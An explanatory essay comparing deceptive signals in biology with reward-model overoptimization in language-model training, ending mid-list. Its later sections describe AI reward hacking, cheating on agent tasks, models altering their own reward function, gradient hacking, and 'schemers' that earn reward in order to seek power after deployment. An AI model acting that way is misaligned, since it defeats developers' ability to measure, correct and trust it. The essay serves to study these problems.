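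Females may be able to limit the damage. Wong, Salzmann and Schiestl found in *Pollinator attractiveness increases with distance from flowering orchids* that females attracted more males farther from the flowers. None of these experiments measured how many offspring the wasps left, so the size of the lifetime harm is uncertain. But selection on orchids clearly made the scent a less reliable sign that a female is near.

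### A cuckoo chick that sounds like a brood

Reed warbler chicks beg by opening their brightly coloured mouths and calling. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) found in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* that the parents combine the two signals to adjust how much food they bring, and that together the signals indicate the chicks' needs better than either alone. A common cuckoo chick, which throws the warblers' own young out of the nest, has only one mouth to show. It compensates with exaggerated calls, and the parents bring it as much food as they would bring a whole brood.

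The same researchers tested the calls separately by replacing a host's brood with a single blackbird chick. Times Higher Education reported that the chick received one chick's share of food on its own, but enough for a brood when the researchers played recorded cuckoo calls beside it. The chick's size and appearance were the same in both cases, so the calls must have made the difference. Kilner and colleagues concluded that the cuckoo does not succeed by copying the brood's full display. Like the bee orchid, it exploits the cues that the receiver responds to.

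Selection on cuckoos could favour louder begging because a cuckoo has no siblings to harm, whereas a warbler chick that takes more than its share deprives siblings that share many of its genes. In a comparison of bird species that Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) cite, chicks begged more intensely where nestmates were likely to be less closely related, which fits this explanation. But Lichtenstein and Dearborn point out that parasitic chicks may simply need more food. If so, part of the cuckoo's call accurately signals hunger, although to birds that are not its parents.

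### Embryos that produce more of a hormone

A sender and a receiver can also belong to the same species. McCoy and Haig (2020) argue in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* that human embryos compete to pass a chemical test set by their mothers' bodies. At least 22% of embryos, and possibly more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. A mother whose body ends a failing pregnancy early saves resources for a later child. The embryo has only one chance to live, so selection can favour embryos that appear healthier than they are.

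The test depends on progesterone, a hormone that maintains the lining of the womb. In early pregnancy it comes from the corpus luteum, a structure that forms in the ovary after ovulation. Luteinizing hormone from the mother's pituitary gland stimulates the corpus luteum, but the amount required rises quickly, and without enough stimulation the mother menstruates. Embryos of monkeys, apes and humans produce their own version of luteinizing hormone, *chorionic gonadotropin* or CG, which keeps the corpus luteum working.

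McCoy and Haig suggest that CG began as a kind of forgery, which let an embryo continue the pregnancy whatever the result of any earlier test. Mothers then evolved to require more of it. Because making CG takes working cellular machinery, healthier embryos produced more, and the forged signal became a useful proxy for viability. Embryos in turn evolved ways to raise the level without being healthier. The concentration $C$ that builds up under steady production is

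$$C = \frac{R\,t_{1/2}}{\ln 2},$$

where $R$ is the amount added per unit of volume each hour and $t_{1/2}$ is the half-life in hours. Doubling either one doubles the concentration. Primates have increased production through extra copies of a CG gene: humans have six in each set of chromosomes, and rhesus macaques have three. Human CG also lasts far longer than luteinizing hormone, with a half-life of 11 hours or more compared with less than half an hour. Horses evolved a long-lasting CG independently.

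An invented example shows how this could escalate:

| Stage | Weak embryo's CG | Healthy embryo's CG | Level required | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 120 | 100 | Healthy only |
| Embryos double production | 120 | 240 | 100 | Both |
| Mothers require more | 120 | 240 | 200 | Healthy only |

At the last stage the test works as well as it did at first, but with twice as much hormone. A healthy embryo that still produces only 120 would now fail, so neither side can easily go back. McCoy and Haig call this a *proxy treadmill*. Goodhart's law describes the middle stage, when the proxy no longer separates healthy embryos from weak ones.

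The gene copies and half-lives have been measured, but the order of the evolutionary steps is inferred, and McCoy and Haig present the forgery as a conjecture. They predict that the mothers' hormone receptors also evolved rapidly, which would be stronger evidence of a contest than high hormone levels alone.

### When receivers fail to resist

Mothers that raise the required level behave as honest-signalling theory predicts. The theory holds that animals keep responding to a signal only if it is informative enough to be worth the response. A signal can stay reliable because faking it would do the faker more harm than good, or because it depends on something physical that a weak animal cannot fake. If orchids make a scent unreliable, selection should favour wasps that resist it, and the deception should fade.

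Some hosts do evolve resistance. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports that birds have evolved to reject cuckoo eggs and attack adult cuckoos. But rejection also has disadvantages for the hosts, and in wasps the equivalent disadvantages may be large enough to prevent resistance from evolving at all.

Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, modelled this trade-off. Real females vary in their signal around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of one. Mimics vary by the same amount around an average of $x$, and a male accepts anything within a distance $y$ of zero. Applying their formulas to three cases gives:

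| Mimics' average, $x$ | Male's limit, $y$ | Mimics accepted | Real females rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 16% | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 16% | 74% |

Once the mimics have moved from 3 to 1, a male can return to his old rate of mistakes only by turning away three quarters of the real females. If the mimics become perfect, he accepts both with the same probability $p$, and his rate of successful mating becomes

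$$w = \frac{1-\alpha}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha r_2 + r_3\,\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the proportion of mimics among the mimics and females he meets, $r_2$ is what he loses by mating with a mimic, and $r_3$ is what he loses by rejecting either one, both relative to what he loses in a real mating. A choosier male has a lower $p$, which makes the last term larger and $w$ smaller, so being choosy only hurts him, however common the mimics are and however much he loses by mating with them. In many runs of the model, males become choosier while the mimicry is rough and then, in Lehtonen and Whitehead's words, "give up".

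The outcome depends largely on how much mimicry reduces the mimic's own fitness. If the reduction is small, mimics win even when being fooled greatly harms the receiver. This may be true of scent, since some *Ophrys* orchids attract bees with compounds from the waxy layer that keeps the plant from drying out. If mimicry and being fooled both greatly reduce fitness, receivers can win. A stable stalemate appears when mimicry greatly reduces fitness but the mimic has few other ways to reproduce. This case illustrates the *life-dinner principle*, named for the difference between a predator, which loses only a meal when a chase fails, and its prey, which would lose its life. An orchid that deceives no males may set no seed, while a deceived wasp can still mate later. However, the model kept the females' signal fixed, so receivers could not escape deception through females evolving a new scent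 that orchids do not yet produce.

Learning is faster than evolution, but senders can evolve ways around it too. In *A cognitive analysis of deceptive pollination*, stingless bees learned to avoid an artificial flower of a colour that never gave food, then preferred a different colour that was equally empty. They also gave up sooner on patches with a single colour than on mixed patches. An orchid species with flowers of several colours could therefore keep deceiving bees that have learned from their first mistake. Lehtonen and Whitehead say it is unknown whether the wasps' avoidance of orchid patches is an evolved defence or an ordinary part of how males search for mates.

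### Fisher's runaway process

Peacocks' tails are harder to fit into this view. Ronald Fisher argued that a female preference and a male ornament can strengthen each other because offspring inherit both. Suppose half of a population carries a gene for long tails and half carries a gene for preferring them, and the two genes are independent at first. Either sex can carry either gene, but only males grow the tails and only females choose mates. Females with the preference mate only with long-tailed males, and the others mate at random. Every female has the same number of young, long tails do not reduce survival, and offspring inherit each gene from either parent with equal probability.

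| Generation | Carry the long-tail gene | Carry the preference gene |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| First | 62.5% | 50% |
| Second | 71.9% | 51.3% |

The preference spreads even though choosy females have no more young than the others. Their offspring often inherit the preference from the mother and a long tail from the father, so in the first generation 55% of those with the long-tail gene also carry the preference, compared with 42% of the rest. When females choose long-tailed males, they unknowingly favour males that carry the preference too.

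Females in this example rank males by tail length, so they optimize a cue under the working definition. But no separate lineage gains at their expense. A female that picks a long-tailed male has sons that other females will pick, whereas a wasp gets nothing from an orchid. If attractive sons are all she gains, tail length is a good guide to that benefit, even if long tails make her sons easier for predators to catch.

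Kidd (2022), in *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, compares Fisherian runaway with *gradient hacking*, a possible failure in AI training in which a model with its own objective influences its training to protect that objective. Kidd concludes that runaway is not gradient hacking, because no agent chooses long tails as the proxy. The preference for them may have arisen at random and grown through feedback. Kidd does see one similarity, which is that females' preferences prevent selection from favouring a smaller tail, even though it would help a peacock escape predators. Kidd also suggests that something close to gradient hacking might arise in training without any agent directing it.

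However, Kidd goes too far in describing the runaway as a failure in terms of fitness, because mating success is part of fitness. A peacock that dies young but fathers more chicks than his rivals has higher fitness than they do, even if the whole population would survive better with shorter tails.

Some animals do deceive their mates, and these cases fit the adversarial view better. McCoy and Haig describe long-tailed dance flies, in which males bring food to females and prefer those with swollen abdomens, which seem to indicate developing eggs. Before joining a mating swarm, females swallow air and inflate pouches on their abdomens, hiding how developed their eggs are. In a related species without pouches, abdomen size still indicates egg development. Fisher's process can then make it hard for females to stop preferring a signal that has become unreliable. A peahen that ignored tails because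 they no longer indicated health would have sons that most other females rejected, so selection may add a new test while the old preference remains.

### Plastic and processed food

Plastic that smells of dimethyl sulfide can harm a petrel much as an orchid harms a wasp, but nobody designed it to attract birds. Attracting more petrels would not help a manufacturer sell more bags, so no process favours the bags that attract petrels best.

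Food companies, in contrast, can profit from a stronger response. John and colleagues list sweetness and saltiness among the brain's proxies for nutrition. A company that tries several recipes and keeps the best seller selects for whatever makes people buy, which may include both tastes. Two processes then work on the same cue, since the eater chooses among the foods on sale and the seller chooses which foods to offer. Ripe fruit sells better than unripe fruit, so better sales need not mean worse food. The harm comes when the cheapest way to increase appeal does nothing for nutrition or reduces it.

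Buyers can look for other signs of quality, and sellers can adjust to those too. McCoy and Haig mention manufacturers that label a food "low-fat" and add sugar to it. The label remains true, but buyers can no longer use it to judge whether the food is healthy. Sellers usually need customers to return, so they have good reason to avoid selling food that makes people ill the same evening. They have less reason to avoid causing an illness that takes thirty years to develop and that no customer can trace to one product. Inherited tastes also change far too slowly to keep up with changes in recipes.

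Plastic smells of dimethyl sulfide whether or not the smell attracts petrels. Food companies, however, adjust their recipes in response to what shoppers buy. If shoppers lost their taste for sugar, the companies would start changing their recipes as soon as sales fell.

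## How training against a reward model differs

A food company can see what shoppers buy. Developers of a language model could likewise ask people to judge every response the model writes during training, but this would be slow and expensive, so they usually collect a limited number of judgements and train a reward model to predict the rest.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers call the whole procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A starting model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model that gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The standard way to connect scores with choices, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also use, is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

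$$\Pr(\text{person prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

The predicted chance is 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if $y$ is one point ahead. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. With a one-point gap, this loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they prefer the other, so a wrong prediction causes a larger correction.

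The reward model can learn to predict these choices from features that have little to do with quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a case from 2026 in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Such a rule might cause few errors on the responses people compared but many more once a policy starts apologizing in every answer.

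### From a score to a policy

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the second stage as a loop. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a copy of the starting model is used to work out a penalty for moving away from it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy, which writes new responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the objective as

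$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the starting model. If the starting model apologizes in 10% of its responses and the policy in 50%, and nothing else differs, the divergence is 0.51. The divergence rises to 2.30 if the policy always apologizes.

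*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a starting model has three possible responses. Two have a probability of 49% each. Their qualities are 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of only 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its score to 0.64. The proxy still looks good across the starting model's responses, where score and quality have a correlation of 0.88.

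The policy that maximizes the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Applying this to the three responses gives:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of the third response | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
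| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |

At first, weakening the penalty moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one. Once the mediocre response has almost disappeared, the score can rise further only if the policy replaces good responses with bad ones. Pursuing the proxy past the point where the goal stops improving is called overoptimization.

### Petrels chosen by score

In this loop, the reward model scores every response, but nobody measures the response's quality. Changing one thing in the petrel example shows why this matters.

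Suppose that half the petrels follow the smell of dimethyl sulfide and that plastic has already arrived, so followers leave 1.6 offspring and the others 1.8. Natural selection would reduce the followers' share from 50% to 47% in one generation. Now suppose that a breeder, as in the earlier aviary example, chooses the next generation by a score for smell-seeking, which is 2.2 for followers and 1.8 for the others. If each type receives places in proportion to its score, followers take 2.2 of every 4.0 places, and their share rises to 55%, as it did before the plastic arrived.

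| Generation | Followers, chosen by offspring | Followers, chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 55% |
| 10 | 24% | 88% |

The score replaces the number of offspring in Price's equation, so nothing corrects the mistake. After ten generations under the breeder, the number of offspring the average bird could raise has fallen from 1.70 to 1.62, whereas under natural selection it would have risen to 1.75.

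Training a policy resembles the breeder's method. In the version used in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A poor response with a high score therefore becomes more common. People's views of quality shaped the reward model when they made their comparisons, but those views have no further influence unless someone collects new judgements or checks the policy's responses.

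### Measuring the gap with a gold scorer

To measure overoptimization, researchers must know the true quality of many responses. Because asking people is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

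They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with the penalty set to zero in most runs. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

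The score $R$ is zero for the starting model. In these formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, so $\beta$ is no longer the strength of the penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the distance follows directly from the number of responses:

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the curve gives:

| Responses sampled, $n$ | Distance, $d$ | Gold score, $R$ |
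|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

Choosing among 1,000 responses is hardly better than taking the first one, and choosing among 10,000 is worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to overoptimization, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Reinforcement learning moved much farther from that model than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so this distance is a poor way to compare the two methods.

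Of the four Goodhart variants, Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produced responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would have made the gains smaller but not reversed them. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it. The experiment also leaves out the errors of human labelers, who sometimes choose a response that only looks good.

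### Overoptimization without learning

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy never changes, and only the rule for choosing among its responses favours high scores. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a policy that pursues reward, or even one that has ever received any. The prompts and the reward model also stay the same as $n$ grows, so the growing error comes only from searching over more responses.

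Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The highest-scoring response is often one that the reward model has overrated, and a larger pool is likely to contain more extreme overestimates.

True quality does not always decline, however. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, true quality under best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple case in which it rises throughout. If a proxy overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, so more search does no harm.

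Wahi also reports a failure that came from changing a prompt, without any change to the model. Revising a system's instructions raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, because its responses now used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system did not become more precise at identifying defects.

A separate reward model isn't necessary either, since some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to such methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores, and found it described them well.

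### Overoptimization in newer models

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with a newer kind of proxy. For tasks such as giving medical advice, developers often write a list of criteria for each prompt and have a language model judge how many a response meets. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, grade responses to separate test questions.

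On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in a judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. Since judging errors that changed with the policy could still do so, they also examined the responses, which had become more uniform and template-like.

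Aouad and colleagues asked how much more optimization a larger set of comparisons can support. They derived upper and lower limits on the achievable gain, both of which grow roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further movement brings no extra gain and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes progress expensive. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so by this formula 500 times as much data increases the achievable gain by only about 40%.

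They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line explained only 57%. Sharply diminishing returns are therefore well supported, at least when a model is used in place of people.

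### When maximizing a proxy does harm

Experiments with particular reward models cannot establish how common overoptimization is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied this by generating many small artificial environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward peaked and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. Because they chose the environments and rewards, this figure doesn't estimate the risk in real training, but it shows that optimizing a flawed proxy often causes no such decline.

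They explain the declines geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point in a region with flat sides, and each reward increases in one direction across that region. In an invented two-dimensional example, the true reward is $3x - y$ and the proxy is $x + y$, where $x$ can't exceed 1 and $y$ can't exceed 3. A policy that starts at $(0,0)$ and climbs the proxy as steeply as possible first moves to $(1,1)$, which raises the true reward from 0 to 2. Since $x$ is now at its limit, the policy can only raise the proxy further by increasing $y$, which lowers the true reward. It moves along the edge to $(1,3)$, where the true reward is back to 0, even though neither reward function has changed.

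Kwa and colleagues examined a different condition, the size of the reward model's rare errors. If the score is the true quality plus an error with a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can gain a lot of reward from a few wildly overrated responses while barely changing from the starting model.

For example, suppose that scores above $t$ have probability $1/t^2$ under the starting model. Responses that score at least 1,000 then have an average score of 2,000. A policy that produces them one time in a hundred raises its average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Producing responses that score at least 100,000 just one time in ten thousand raises the average by about as much, with a divergence of 0.001. Nearly all the policy's responses stay the same, so their quality doesn't improve. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a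 standard deviation of 1, reaching 1,000 one time in a hundred would require a divergence of about 5,000, and the KL penalty would easily prevent that.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. When errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the penalty can raise expected quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. An earlier essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explains the same contrast for a process that simply selects high scores. "Catastrophic" in this work means no better than the starting model. The result can be worse than a random choice only when errors depend on quality.

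The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. A search for text that one of them would overrate found only small gains in score for responses that the starting model would almost never write. Their proof shows that harmful policies exist, but it does not show that training will find them. The result identifies a weakness in relying on the penalty but does not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

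The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), asks when maximizing a proxy does harm because it leaves out something of value. The argument uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which every valuable feature of the world uses limited resources. If the proxy covers only some features, maximizing it pushes all the others to their lowest possible level. Neth considers three conditions under which this might be bad:

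- *Compactness*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, restricts the combination of true value and available resources. With it, maximizing the proxy is harmful if some omitted feature can fall low enough. Neth objects that there may be a floor that stops it, and that the condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit.
- *Minimal Balance* requires that the best achievable state keep at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce the best state, though it may still improve on the present one.
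- *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature be above its minimum now, and that every state in which it reached the minimum be worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse than doing nothing.

In Neth's example, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ are equally valuable, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing only the proxy, happiness, ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a total value of 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of $(3,3)$, where the total is 6, but a slight gain from $(2,2)$, where it is 4, so whether optimizing the proxy does harm depends on the starting point.

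A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model every improvement makes something else worse, whereas people often gain from things like better designs without losing anything else. The objection is fair for the early stages of optimization, but it matters less for Neth's conclusions, which concern the end of the process, when no such improvements remain.

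Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more alarming conclusion about very capable systems that maximize a fixed proxy for outcomes. They prove a lower limit on how much information the proxy must contain to be safe. The limit is higher when good outcomes are rarer among those an arbitrary objective would produce, and when it is harder to know in advance which outcomes will be achievable.

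How alarming the result is depends on the numbers. Suppose that safe performance means an expected true reward of 0.5 out of 1, that maximizing an arbitrary objective would give about 0.01, and that even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but not impossible number. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be vastly larger in practice, and suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but they argue that allowing some generalization would not solve the problem.

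They also prove that a small amount of information can still be useful if optimization is weak enough. For any amount of information, some combination of proxy and optimization level does better than acting without information.

### Safeguards and their counterparts in evolution

The most direct safeguard is to collect fresh human labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model, which lets true quality influence training again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that their reinforcement learning curve starts afresh after each round. With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that travels a distance of 5 against one reward model ends with a gold score of 0.98. If it travels the same distance in four equal rounds, each with a new reward model, it ends with 4.44. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes every round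 works as well as the first. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining slows overoptimization, but the gains shrink from one round to the next.

Natural selection on petrels needs no fresh labels, because in every generation it depends on how many chicks they raise. Retraining a reward model is more like selection changing the standard that an animal or its body uses. If McCoy and Haig are right about human pregnancy, this happened when mothers evolved to require more of a hormone that embryos had begun to overproduce. Such a change takes many generations and needs suitable inherited variation, whereas developers can decide to collect new labels at any time.

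Early stopping ends optimization before the true reward declines. Khalaf and colleagues choose the best $n$ by comparing proxy scores with true scores on a sample of responses. Karwowski and colleagues' method needs no true scores, only a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree. If that limit is correct, the method guarantees that the true reward won't decline, but it often stops too soon, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't tell in advance where the decline will begin and should therefore set a firm limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. Forecasts are sometimes possible, since Gao and colleagues predicted successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$, but they had a gold model to fit their curve. Forecasting is harder for developers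 who can measure quality only occasionally.

Natural selection has no early stopping. In the checkerspot butterflies that switched to plantain, it kept favouring the new plant until none of them used the old one. Something closer to early stopping may exist within an animal's life. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* guessed, without giving evidence, that the brainstem limits overoptimization by making rewards level off and fade with time.

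Developers can also keep changing what the proxy rewards. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single trick would always raise the score. On the science questions, dropping half of them raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. That score was still 16.4 points below its peak, so the method reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. A changing environment might similarly keep an animal from relying on a single cue, but natural environments don't change for that purpose.

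The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given distance from the starting model. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. Heredity also limits how far a population can move in one generation, because chicks resemble their parents. This is more like another feature of their algorithm, which discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy. The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model throughout training, whereas petrels lose no fitness merely by differing from their distant ancestors.

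## Whether the trained policy itself pursues the reward

Natural selection shaped petrels according to how many chicks they raised, but no petrel counts its descendants or tries to increase their number. Similarly, a reward model can score every response without the policy representing the score or aiming at it, as can happen in best-of-n sampling. But training might also produce a policy that pursues the score itself, and then both training and the policy would be optimizing the same proxy.

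### Three ways to earn a high score

Suppose developers reward a coding model for the share of tests that its programs pass. Several kinds of policy could do well:

- A policy with *habits* repeats patterns that happened to score well in training, without considering what they will achieve.
- A policy that pursues a *correlate* of reward looks for ways to bring about something that usually goes with a high score, such as passing the tests or doing what the user wants.
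- A policy that aims at the *score* works out what the scorer rewards and does that.

Counting a policy's successes or failures doesn't show whether it pursues the reward. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios in which agents carry out ordinary tasks. The model could have cheated that often because it had a habit of cutting corners, was searching for ways to pass tests, or was trying to please a scorer.

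The table shows how a habitual policy, one that pursues passing tests, and one that aims at the score behave differently when circumstances change.

| Policy | It learns that its usual method no longer passes the tests | It learns that the scorer now rewards something else |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual | Keeps using the method | Keeps using the method |
| Pursues passing tests | Looks for another way to pass | Still tries to pass the tests |
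| Aims at the score | Looks for another way to pass | Does what the scorer now rewards |

The change in the right-hand column corresponds to making a rat's food pellets repellent to test whether the rat presses a lever out of habit. The policy must learn about the new scorer without being trained on its scores, because enough of that training could change all three policies.

### Turner's argument and the replies

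In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of the policies that reinforcement learning produces. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods. The simplest of these responds to a reward $r(y)$ for a response $y$ by changing the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction that makes the response more likely, and the reward determines how far the parameters move that way. The policy itself may never receive the reward as an input.

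In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's routines for recognizing and picking up rubbish. If the robot later discovers that the button causes the reward, that doesn't automatically give it a reason to press the button, because its existing motives concern rubbish.

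Turner also rejected the general inference that selecting for something produces agents that pursue it. Evolution selected animals for inclusive fitness without producing animals that pursue it, so selecting policies by reward need not produce policies that pursue reward. The biological example is sound here because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, but we can't infer from it how likely a particular training run is to produce a policy that pursues reward.

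Critics replied that a policy that understands its situation well can score higher by choosing what it expects the scorer to reward. Suppose one programming task in ten has a faulty test that only a wrong program passes. A tendency to do the task properly scores 0.9 on average, and a tendency to aim at the score gets 1.0. If each round of training scales the shares of these tendencies in proportion to their scores, as the breeder did with petrels, the tendency to aim at the score grows from 1% to more than 50% after 44 rounds.

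In this example, score-seeking never appears if its initial share is zero. This fits Turner's emphasis on computations that already exist when reward arrives. A tendency to pass tests by any means would also score 1.0, so the higher score explains why training might favour cheating, but not why the policy would pursue the score itself.

Another critic questioned Turner's use of human examples, arguing that much more than reinforcement learning seems to shape human motives, so people's failure to pursue reward single-mindedly is weak evidence about what a trained policy pursues. *Two notions of a goal* separates choosing actions from learning through feedback, and notes a further difference: people do both at once, whereas a model whose training has ended only chooses actions.

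*Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim, namely that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximize its reward function. This version does not settle how often such policies do act to maximize it.

Turner later withdrew one of the original arguments, that an agent could not pursue reward early in training because it would not yet know about reward. Language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not make it a model's main aim.

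Turner also distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. An Anthropic experiment led a model by stages towards altering its own reward function, and the model altered it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to control the reward signal, but a policy can aim for a high score without altering the reward function.

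### What training selects for

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a way to predict which motivations training will favour. They ask what a policy with a given motivation would do in training, and whether those actions would help the motivation keep its influence over the model after deployment. If so, they call the motivation *fit*, a term borrowed from biology.

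In their main example, a coding model receives reward for passing tests and for a reward model's score. A motivation to write correct programs isn't maximally fit, because the model could earn more by also passing faulty tests and exploiting the reward model's errors. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could be maximally fit:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at reward, at influence after deployment, or at something closely connected with them.
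- *Schemers* have a further goal, such as long-term power, and earn reward so that they can pursue it after deployment.
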